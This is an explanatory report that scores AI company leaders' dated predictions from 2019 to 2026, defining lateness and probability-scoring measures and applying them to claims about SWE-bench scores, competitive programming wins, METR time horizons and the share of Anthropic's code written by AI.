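# How AI company leaders' short-range predictions have turned out, 2019 to 2026

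## What counts as a resolved prediction, and how lateness is measured

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind; Elon Musk founded xAI; and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Since 2019, they and their senior colleagues have put dates on many of their claims about the future, such as how much computer code AI would write within a few months or when a machine would match human experts in most fields. Many of those dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened.

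Little of that checking has been done. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review adds that some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years, and that if those leaders are right, institutions would have to compress much of their preparation radically. Institutions therefore have a practical reason to know how far to trust such dates.

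The question is which of two patterns fits the leaders' record since 2019. They may keep announcing short deadlines that stay equally far off as time passes, as has happened with robotaxis and fusion plants, or the things they predict may arrive modestly late.

### Which claims qualify

An AI company leader is a founder, chief executive or other senior officer of a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A statement counts only if the speaker held such a position on the day it was made. Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before he left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, so his statements at both companies count. Predictions by independent researchers, investors and chip makers are included only for comparison.

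A claim qualifies if a leader made it publicly in 2019 or later, outsiders can check it, and its lead time (the time from the statement to its stated deadline) is five years or less. It becomes a resolved prediction once the deadline passes or the event happens. A claim due at the end of 2026 or later that has not yet come true stays open and gets no verdict.

A prediction must have been public when it was made. A later recollection does not count without a dated statement from the time, because people tend to remember the predictions that worked. In an interview on 10 March 2025, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues had once predicted that in five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Models did both by 2025, but his recollection alone does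 not qualify.

Some evidence supports the five-year limit. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of old forecasts and found that only the forecaster's method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. If a record mixed three-month claims with thirty-year claims, its overall accuracy would mostly reflect the proportion of each. The limit also excludes little usable data, because few predictions made after 2019 with longer lead times have come due.

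The hardest condition for a prediction to meet is that it can be checked. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) contrasts a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which one measurement settles, with a 1964 forecast of "wide access" to a central data store between 1971 and 1991. The 1964 forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast put the number of cities with more than a million people at 400 in 2000, and the researchers who checked it found two sources, neither with a figure for that exact year. The problem is worse for claims about AI because much of the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belongs to the companies whose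 leaders made the claims, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

A prediction also differs from a goal and from a product promise, though they can sound the same in a keynote speech. In a hypothetical example, "We aim to have an automated software tester by June" is a goal. A company may set targets that it expects to miss half the time, so a missed goal is weak evidence about anyone's foresight. A goal counts only if the leader also says that he expects to reach it. "We will release the tester in June" is a promise. The speaker controls most of the outcome and can meet the date by releasing something weaker under the same name, so launch dates form a separate group. "By June the tester will find more faults than most human testers" is a prediction, because no decision by the company can make it true. The distinction is less clear when leaders predict how much their own staff will use their own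 product, because they can order the staff to use it.

A claim made from mixed motives still counts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) says that a company may describe a product as near-term to attract customers or capital. That possibility is a reason to check the claim.

### One claim taken apart

At the same event, Amodei made one of the industry's best-known short-range predictions. He said that a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". The claim has an event (AI writes 90 percent), a population (the code), a deadline (between 10 June and 10 September 2025) and a hedge ("I think"). Changing any of these can change whether the prediction counts as correct.

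The biggest obstacle to resolving the prediction is that he did not say whose code it covered. If, to use invented figures, AI wrote 92 percent of new code at Anthropic on 10 September 2025 but 40 percent worldwide, the prediction would be right for Anthropic and wrong for the world. The transcript supports either reading. The phrase "what we are finding", in the same sentence, suggests he was describing the company's own experience, but he was answering a question about employment across the economy.

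When a speaker gives a range of dates, this report treats the far end as the deadline and the near end as a stricter test. For example, if Anthropic's share crossed 90 percent on 1 August, the claim was late against the three-month date but early against the six-month one.

Whether the event has happened depends on what "writing" means. A programmer may accept a suggestion from an AI system and then rewrite half of it, so counting first drafts gives a higher code share (the fraction of a stated body of code that AI wrote) than counting only the lines that no person touched. New Space Economy recommends separating technical feasibility, demonstration, deployment, adoption and economic effect, since a forecast can be right about one stage and wrong about the next. Amodei's phrase "is writing" concerns adoption, so a model that could write 90 percent of the code would not fulfil the prediction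 if programmers still typed most of it themselves.

In his next sentence he said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. Three days later Fortune (2025) reported the 90 percent claim as one about "all the code produced", the broadest reading of which code he meant. The article's text kept the "may" of the twelve-month claim, but the caption under Amodei's photograph dropped it. So predictions must be judged on the wording in a transcript, a recording or the leader's own text wherever one exists.

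When a prediction's wording allows both a narrow and a broad reading, this report gives a verdict on each. Other scorers choose one reading. For example, *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which grades an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was right about one claim if it is read narrowly, to mean that the most advanced models stay proprietary. It then grades a broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depend on it. That approach is honest and the reason is fair, but the choice of reading often decides the verdict.

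### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Condition | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | The event happened by the deadline | 1 or less |
| Met late | The event happened after the deadline | Above 1 |
| Not met | The deadline has passed and the event has not happened | Only a minimum |
| Cannot be settled | The wording or the public evidence does not decide | None |

Most scorecards don't measure lateness. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own forecasts as hit, partial or miss, and counts anything that hasn't happened within about a year as a miss. In 2023 it predicted that some group would spend more than a billion dollars on training a single model. It graded this a miss a year later, but the prediction came true after that. This method is reasonable for testing one-year forecasts, but it doesn't record how late a prediction was. An older defence study, summarised by New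 Space Economy, also distinguished whether an event would happen from when. It found that experts were best at predicting whether, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when.

This report splits a compound claim into its parts and scores each as met or not met, with no verdict of "partly right". The State of AI Report gives half credit for partials, which raises its record from 48 to 57 percent, and it advises readers to treat partials with suspicion. For example, the State of AI Report forecast that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and also affect the 2026 election results. It gave itself a partial because the effect on the results was missing, whereas this report counts only the campaign issue claim as met. A claim with a threshold is met only if the figure reaches it, so a code share of 88 percent does not meet a claim of 90 percent.

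Different graders can give the same predictions very different scores. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 percent accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, while Dan Luu graded the same list and arrived at 7 percent. The admirers counted 12 predictions that were "off by a year or two", but excluding those only lowers their figure to 78 percent. Nearly all of the gap comes from disagreement about whether the events happened at all, so the resolution criterion, the exact test that decides a prediction, has to be in place before anyone looks at the outcome.

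### Slip, slip ratio and slip rate

The slip is the plain delay:

slip = date of the event − deadline

If a chief executive says on 1 January 2023 that a model will pass a particular professional exam within twelve months, and a model passes it on 1 July 2024, the slip is six months. The slip is negative if the predicted event happens early.

Six months means one thing for a promise of three months and another for a promise of four years, so the slip ratio sets the time the event took against the time the speaker allowed:

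slip ratio = (date of the event − date of the statement) ÷ (deadline − date of the statement)

The examination took 18 months and the executive had predicted 12, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means exactly on time, and 2 means twice as long as predicted.

Measuring lateness requires both the length of the delay and the slip ratio, which is the actual time divided by the predicted time. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei looked back over three years and said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was speaking of the broad trend. For a single deadline, a one-year delay gives a slip ratio of 1.25 on a four-year claim, which most people would forgive, but a ratio of 5 on a three-month claim.

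Some leaders repeat a prediction with a new date before the event arrives. The slip rate measures how fast the date retreats:

slip rate = (new deadline − old deadline) ÷ (date of the new statement − date of the old one)

If someone says in January 2022 that a household robot will go on sale by January 2024, and says in January 2023 that it will go on sale by July 2024, the deadline has moved six months in twelve, a slip rate of 0.5. At a rate of 1, the predicted date stays the same distance away, and above 1 it gets further away. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029. The date had moved 18 years in 15, a slip rate of 1.2.

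The slip rate determines the final slip ratio if the deadline retreats steadily. At a slip rate of r, each passing year brings the event only 1 − r years nearer. An original lead time of L years then takes L ÷ (1 − r) years to run out, so the final slip ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − r). A slip rate of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.25, a rate of 0.5 gives 2, and a rate of 0.9 gives 10. Modest lateness and an ever-receding deadline therefore differ only in how close the slip rate is to 1. This calculation holds only if the predicted event stays the same. If a leader first predicts that AI will write most code and later predicts that it will write all of it, the two dates refer to different events and cannot be used to calculate a slip rate.

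If a claim is still unmet, only the minimum of its slip ratio is known. Statisticians call such a case censored. If a leader allowed one year in January 2024 and the event had still not happened in January 2026, the ratio is at least 2, but it could end at 2.1 or at 20. Leaving such claims out would make the leaders look more punctual than they are, because the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Entering them at their minimum has the same effect to a lesser degree. The median can often be calculated when the average cannot. If three claims came in at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 and two unmet claims stand at no less than 1.8 and 2.6, the median is 1.5 whatever happens later, while the average has no upper limit. A claim that fell due last month adds almost no information so far, because its minimum is barely above 1.

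### Scoring probabilities, and reading them into hedges

Verdicts treat a confident claim and a tentative one alike. When a speaker gives a probability, a scoring rule can take account of it. The most common is the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines as the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score for one claim = (p − o)²

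Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. (Some authors, among them Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened. In bits it is:

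logarithmic score = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are again better, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 1 bit whether or not the event happens. If one set of forecasts averages 3 bits less than another, it placed 2³ = 8 times as much probability on what happened, as *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) explains.

Both rules are proper in the statistical sense, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The rules differ in how they penalise extreme confidence. A 99 percent forecast that fails receives a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier scale and 6.6 bits on the logarithmic one. If a 100 percent forecast fails, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic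 penalty is infinite. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus, where higher scores are better, gives the logarithmic score in that case as minus infinity. Contest organisers sometimes prevent such extreme forecasts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, limits the number of samples in each forecast so that nobody can claim much more than 99 percent.

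AI company leaders seldom give probabilities for their predictions. Amodei did so once in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, when he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years models would equal Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any remote work that people do. At the midpoint of 75 percent, this prediction will get a Brier score of 0.06 and a log score of 0.4 bits if it comes true, or 0.56 and 2 bits if it does not. He gave no probability for his claim about code a few minutes later, which he qualified only with "I think" and "may".

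Turning such words into numbers is risky. In *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, Mauboussin and Mauboussin describe an experiment in which about two dozen NATO officers translated probability words into figures. The officers agreed on some words but differed widely on others. The Mauboussins then put the same kind of question to 1,700 people. The typical respondent took "likely" to mean about 75 percent, according to Klement in *Likely plus likely equals very likely?*. Collins stresses in *How likely is "likely"?* that the answers varied widely. Muehlhauser knew of a proposal to infer forecasters' probabilities from their language but wanted more validation before relying on it.

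With that caution, a plain "will" counts as 95 percent, "likely", "probably" and "I think" as 75, and "may" or "could" as 50. Only the figure for "likely" is supported by a survey; the others are conventions. The figure for "I think" is the most doubtful, because people often say it out of habit. Amodei uses it throughout the interview about things he plainly believes, so a claim that begins with "I think" should also be scored at 95 percent. If the event doesn't happen, that raises the Brier penalty from 0.56 to 0.90. Any judgement of a leader that depends on which score is used is too fragile to keep.

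Hedging a prediction changes its score but not its verdict. If a leader says an event "may" happen within a year and it doesn't, the verdict is still "not met", even though he can truthfully reply that he never said it would. Reading "may" as a 50 percent probability gives a Brier score of 0.25, or a log score of 1 bit, whether or not the event happens, so a leader who always says "may" can never show any skill at prediction.

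## Predictions settled by benchmarks and contests

Predictions about test scores are easy to check because the scores are published. The clearest case in the leaders' record is from November 2024, when Amodei discussed SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can repair real software. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said the best score had risen from 3 percent to 50 percent in ten months and that "in another year we'll probably be at 90%". He added that he didn't know and that it might take less time.

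### The 90 percent score on SWE-bench

Each problem in SWE-bench is a bug report or feature request that programmers once resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The model receives the text of the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve it. Tests that the model never sees then check the change. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others already passed and must still pass, to show that the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems solved.

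Many of the original SWE-bench problems, which date from 2023, were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three labelling each problem. OpenAI then discarded 68.3 percent of those for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other defects. In August 2024 it published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's newest model had scored about 50 percent on this set when Amodei spoke.

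Amodei's 3 percent must come from the older, harder set, since the Verified set did not exist at the start of 2024. Switching sets made the rise look slightly larger than it was. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16 percent of the old set and 33.2 percent of the new one, about twice the share. Doubling the 3 percent to adjust for this gives 6 percent, so the rise on a single set would still have been about 44 points in ten months. At that pace, the remaining 40 points would have taken nine months. Amodei allowed twelve, so he had already assumed some slowing.

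Progress slowed more than that. In February 2026, three months after the deadline, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best score at 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier. That was about nine points short of the prediction. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking of models, attributes the 80.9 percent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The same ranking lists a later OpenAI model at 85 percent, which conflicts with OpenAI's account but would also have fallen short of the prediction.

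The first known score above 90 percent came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. The prediction had a 12-month deadline and was met after 17 months, so the verdict is "met late", with a slip of five months and a slip ratio of 1.4.

A stricter reading would require a model that the public could use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The software vendor CodingFleet (2026) names Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026 with the same score of 93.9, as the first generally available model above 90. On that reading, the wait was 19 months and the ratio was 1.6. "Probably" counts as 75 percent under the convention set out earlier, so the missed deadline gives Amodei a Brier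 score of 0.56.

One reservation about both ratios is that Anthropic, whose chief executive made the prediction, also built the model and ran the test that fulfilled it. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the Mythos figures when they appeared.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Six weeks before Anthropic published that score, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4 percent. Some tests require details that are not in the problem description. One requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. Other tests cover more work than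 the description does. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

These defects limit how high an honest score can go. The 59.4 percent comes to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. A programmer who solved every sound problem and no defective one would score 83.6 percent, and would need to solve 32 defective problems to reach 90. That may be possible, because OpenAI calls the defective problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and a good guess may sometimes satisfy a bad test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", but the research group had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems contain errors, which would allow honest scores of 90 to 95 percent. OpenAI looked more closely at the suspect problems, but it was also retiring a test on which a competitor held the top score.

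The other defect is that models can memorize the answers, because the projects are public and the problems and their solutions appear in training data. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID number alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that setting.

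Anthropic checked its own results for the same fault. It used a Claude model to compare each solution with the original repair and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory, then recalculated the scores without the suspicious problems. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points at the reference setting, which removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's score stayed roughly stable as the filter grew stricter. Anthropic concluded that memory does not explain the improvement, but conceded that the pattern is also consistent with a model that has memorised some of the harder problems. The check is useful, but a Claude model was judging other Claude models, and it could miss solutions that drew on memory without closely resembling the original repair.

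Neither defect changes the formal verdict, because Amodei predicted a score and the published score passed 90 percent five months late. The defects matter more if he meant that models would solve nine in ten fair problems of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 404 of the 500 problems. If at most 27 of those were among the 82 defective problems, it had solved 90 percent of the other 418 by the end of November 2025, and the prediction was roughly on time. Otherwise, the prediction was late. We can't settle this broader reading without knowing how many of the defective problems it solved. The later score of 93.9 percent is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the defective problems to reach it.

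### OpenAI and the title of best competitive programmer

In competitive programming, people write short programs against the clock to solve set problems, and an automatic judge scores them. Altman told students in Tokyo on 3 February 2025 that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". Just before that, he said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering, had ranked about millionth in the world, a later model had reached the top 10,000, o3 had ranked 175th, and an internal model stood at around 50th. *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (University of Tokyo, 2025) describes the event but leaves out the prediction, which comes from listeners' transcriptions of video clips.

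He did not say what would count as being number one. The rank of 175th came from o3's rating on Codeforces, a website that holds regular contests and rates everyone who enters. Outsiders could not check the internal figure of 50th. dhuamanilu (2026), a Codeforces user, reported a rating of 3455 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, but that was after the deadline, for another company's model, and based on Google's own simulation of contests. The public ratings therefore don't settle the claim, and the remaining evidence is from live contests.

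| Contest | Date | Result of OpenAI's system | Beat every human entrant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division | July 2025 | Second | No |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | Summer 2025 | Sixth | No |
| ICPC World Finals | September 2025 | 12 of 12 problems; best human team 11 | Yes |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, both divisions | July 2026 | First in each | Yes |

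The strongest support for Altman's prediction comes from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). According to company statements collected by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, OpenAI's system received the same problems as the students and could run its code, but had no internet access. Its first answer was right on 11 problems, and it solved the twelfth on its ninth attempt. It had the same five-hour limit as the students, and an official judge assessed its answers in parallel with theirs (The Decoder, 2025). Google DeepMind also entered a model, which solved 10 problems and would have placed second among the university teams (Google DeepMind, 2025). If this contest is accepted as the test, OpenAI fulfilled the prediction in seven and a half months, compared with the eleven Altman had allowed, a slip ratio of 0.7.

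But the ICPC is for university students, who compete in teams of three sharing one computer. The world's best individual programmers compete elsewhere, including at the annual final of the Japanese contest site AtCoder. Its heuristic division sets a problem with no perfect answer and ranks programs by how well they do. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, narrowly beat the company's model there in July 2025 after ten hours. OpenAI's models were not good enough in 2025 to compete in AtCoder's algorithm division, which requires exact solutions to mathematically hard problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

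A year later OpenAI won both. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announced an extra prize of 600,000 yen for any human who beat the AI and came first. Nobody won it, although the organisers had picked a problem they thought would favour people. In the algorithm division the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that six months earlier the company's systems could not have solved most of those problems. Six months earlier was January 2026, just after Altman's deadline. His remark makes it less likely that a world-leading system existed at the end of 2025, but it does not prove that people would have won then, since no human solved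 more than three of the five problems.

The claim came true early if winning one leading contest is enough, but late, with a slip ratio of about 1.6, if "number one" means beating the best individuals in the main kinds of contest. The second reading is closer to what Altman said, because he had just been describing a world ranking of individuals. Accepting any single win would also make the test too easy. Sakana AI, a much smaller company, reports that its agent, built on several other companies' models, came first among more than 800 entrants in an ordinary four-hour AtCoder contest. Few people would call it the world's best programmer because of that win. Altman said only "maybe", so his Brier score is 0.25 on either reading.

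### A researcher's forecast of an eight-hour day

For comparison, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher but not an officer at Anthropic, made a forecast in 2025 that relies on a different kind of measurement. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as predicting that models would "be able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026".

The usual yardstick for such claims is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over each. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, since models generally fail more often as tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

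probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is always the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, and the horizon does not measure whether the model could keep running all day.

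METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tracks the results. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, had one of at least 16. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Schrittwieser had forecast only eight hours, so at 50 percent reliability his prediction came true months early.

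An employer would hardly describe someone who fails half their assignments as able to work alone, so METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent reliability. By mid-2026, no model it had measured had reached eight hours by that standard. This is consistent with the results at 50 percent reliability. Under the formula, an 80 percent chance of success requires (t ÷ h)^k to equal one quarter, so the 80 percent horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k). If k is 1, a value chosen here only for illustration, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability has an 80 percent horizon of four hours. It would need a 32-hour horizon at 50 percent to reach eight hours at 80 percent.

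The choice of reliability level can therefore move the date of success by many months. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the same collection, expected horizons to double about every 170 days, and at that pace a fourfold increase takes eleven months. (METR's recent measurements point to faster doubling, which would shorten that time.) Greenblatt specified "50% reliability" in his forecast, so the threshold for judging it is clear. Schrittwieser did not specify a reliability level, and the prediction was met on time at 50 percent but not at 80 percent.

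Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. The deadline has not passed, so the prediction remains open, but no set of tasks could confirm it as worded.

### How far a score carries over to work

Test scores are useful evidence because they can show precisely when a model reached a threshold, other people can often repeat the measurement, and the person who made the prediction can't redefine the event afterwards. But they are less objective than they look, because a model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that feeds it the problem, gives it tools and collects its answers. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a better one. Epoch AI found that scores rose significantly after it improved its own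 scaffold in February 2026.

Differences in test rules can decide whether a prediction comes true. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Anthropic measured 82 percent for Mythos Preview under the standard rules. With corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit, about four times the usual allowance, the result was 92.1 percent. A leader's prediction of 90 percent would have come true only under the second set of rules.

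The tasks are also a narrow sample of a programmer's work. Developers who screened the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified judged that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. For every problem, somebody has already noticed the fault, described it and written tests that recognise a correct repair. At work, much of the effort goes into finding out what is wrong, deciding whether it is worth fixing and choosing a repair that colleagues can maintain. Contest problems are far harder, but they also come with a full statement and an automatic judge, so a system can keep submitting answers until one passes, which a programmer can't do when only a customer can judge the work. OpenAI's system solved the last ICPC problem this way, on its ninth submission.

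Developers' efforts to get high scores also make those scores less informative. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks, as a replacement for the Verified set. Within eight months the best models had gone from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on its public problems, and OpenAI was auditing it for the same kinds of defect. The contest results suggest that part of such a rise is real ability, since contest problems are new to both people and models on the day. How much of that ability is used in ordinary work depends on cost, access to the models and whether people choose to use them, none of which affects a score. Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90 percent of code, which he made four months after his SWE-bench prediction, depends on all three.

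## Predictions about the share of code written by AI

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, a period that ended on 10 September 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he then said, more tentatively, that within a year "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. That year ended on 10 March 2026.

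Both claims implied a steep rise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits until February 2025. (To merge code is to add it to a shared codebase, usually after a colleague has reviewed it.) That month Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs itself. Before then, Claude had mostly suggested snippets for engineers to copy. Rising from the low single digits to 90 percent by September would have required a gain of about 14 percentage points a month.

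### Whose code, and which lines

Amodei's wording can mean all the world's software or Anthropic's code alone. In *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025), Fore took it to mean all software. Amodei's later remarks suggest an even narrower reading, in which the claim held for many of Anthropic's teams but not for the company as a whole.

The AI share also depends on which lines are counted. Besides the code they merge, programmers write a lot that nobody else uses, such as a script that draws one graph and isn't needed the next day. Models probably write a larger share of this throwaway code, because mistakes in it do little harm and asking for another script takes very little effort. Counting all useful code therefore gives a higher AI share than counting only merged lines.

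Ryan Greenblatt examined this claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after Amodei made it. He read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic. His test covers code for the sort of work that the company's employees do or might otherwise have done, measured mainly by what they commit to its repositories. It leaves out synthetic data, which models produce to train other models, and probably scripts that nobody merges. It also leaves out the code that models write during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which they practise on tasks and learn from the results. Models in training can write so much code that including it would push the AI share towards 100 percent whatever the engineers did.

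Greenblatt counts code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, provided it is the kind of thing people write. His example is a web page for viewing experiment results. Including such code favours Amodei's prediction, because it raises the AI share without replacing any code that people would have written.

### Anthropic's share from 2025 to 2026

Around the September deadline, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", according to quotations Redwood Research collected. He added that people thought his prediction was wrong because Anthropic had not laid off 90 percent of its engineers. But only the top of his range meets the 90 percent he predicted. At 70 percent, people would still have been writing 30 percent of the code, three times the share his prediction allowed.

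In October Amodei went further, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction "is absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". News articles then reported that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Greenblatt doesn't blame the journalists much, since Amodei had made the broad claim plainly and qualified it only when pressed.

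Greenblatt thought the broad claim was wrong. He estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines across the company, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. If all useful code counted, he thought the figure was probably closer to 90 than to 50. He based these estimates on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and nobody outside the company could check them. One employee had said at a conference called The Curve that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code, a claim Greenblatt came to regard as plainly false.

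Anthropic's staff and its press office also gave different figures for the share of the company's code written by AI. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that Claude had written all his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company. He had submitted 22 changes for review in one day and 27 the day before, and said he no longer made even small edits by hand. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at between 70 and 90 percent. Even for Claude Code, which Cherny's team builds, the figure was about 90 percent. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon also said that he no longer wrote code. Engineers like these know how they work themselves, but they may be poor judges of how thousands of their colleagues work.

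Anthropic then reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines the company merged to production, meaning the software it runs. The company explained that its leaders' earlier figures of 90 percent or more had included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure, for production code alone, is closer to what Greenblatt's test measures.

This also bears on the previous autumn's argument. If Claude had written 90 percent of merged lines in October 2025, its share must have fallen by May 2026, even though the models had improved considerably and engineers were giving them longer tasks. The recorded share could have fallen because the company's records miss some of Claude's work, but this is unlikely. Greenblatt's account fits the later figures much better than Amodei's first answer to Benioff does. The figures don't confirm Greenblatt's 50 percent, since 40 or 65 percent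 would also be consistent with everything Anthropic has published since.

The May figure probably understates Claude's part in another way, because ordinary software that produces code automatically wrote some of the lines not credited to Claude. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude wrote 82 percent of the merged lines, automatic tools 9 percent and people the other 9. Claude's share of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote would then be 82 ÷ 91, or just over 90 percent. By this count, which is defensible, the company might have reached the threshold by May.

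The latest figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A company has more legal reason to be careful in a prospectus than its chief executive does on a stage, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution. It could be a line, a single edit or a set of changes, and if it is a set of changes, correcting one word counts as much as adding a thousand lines. The prospectus also doesn't include how much of Claude's code reaches production without a person editing it. Anthropic warns in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating figures,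 and the 90 percent figure comes from the same internal records.

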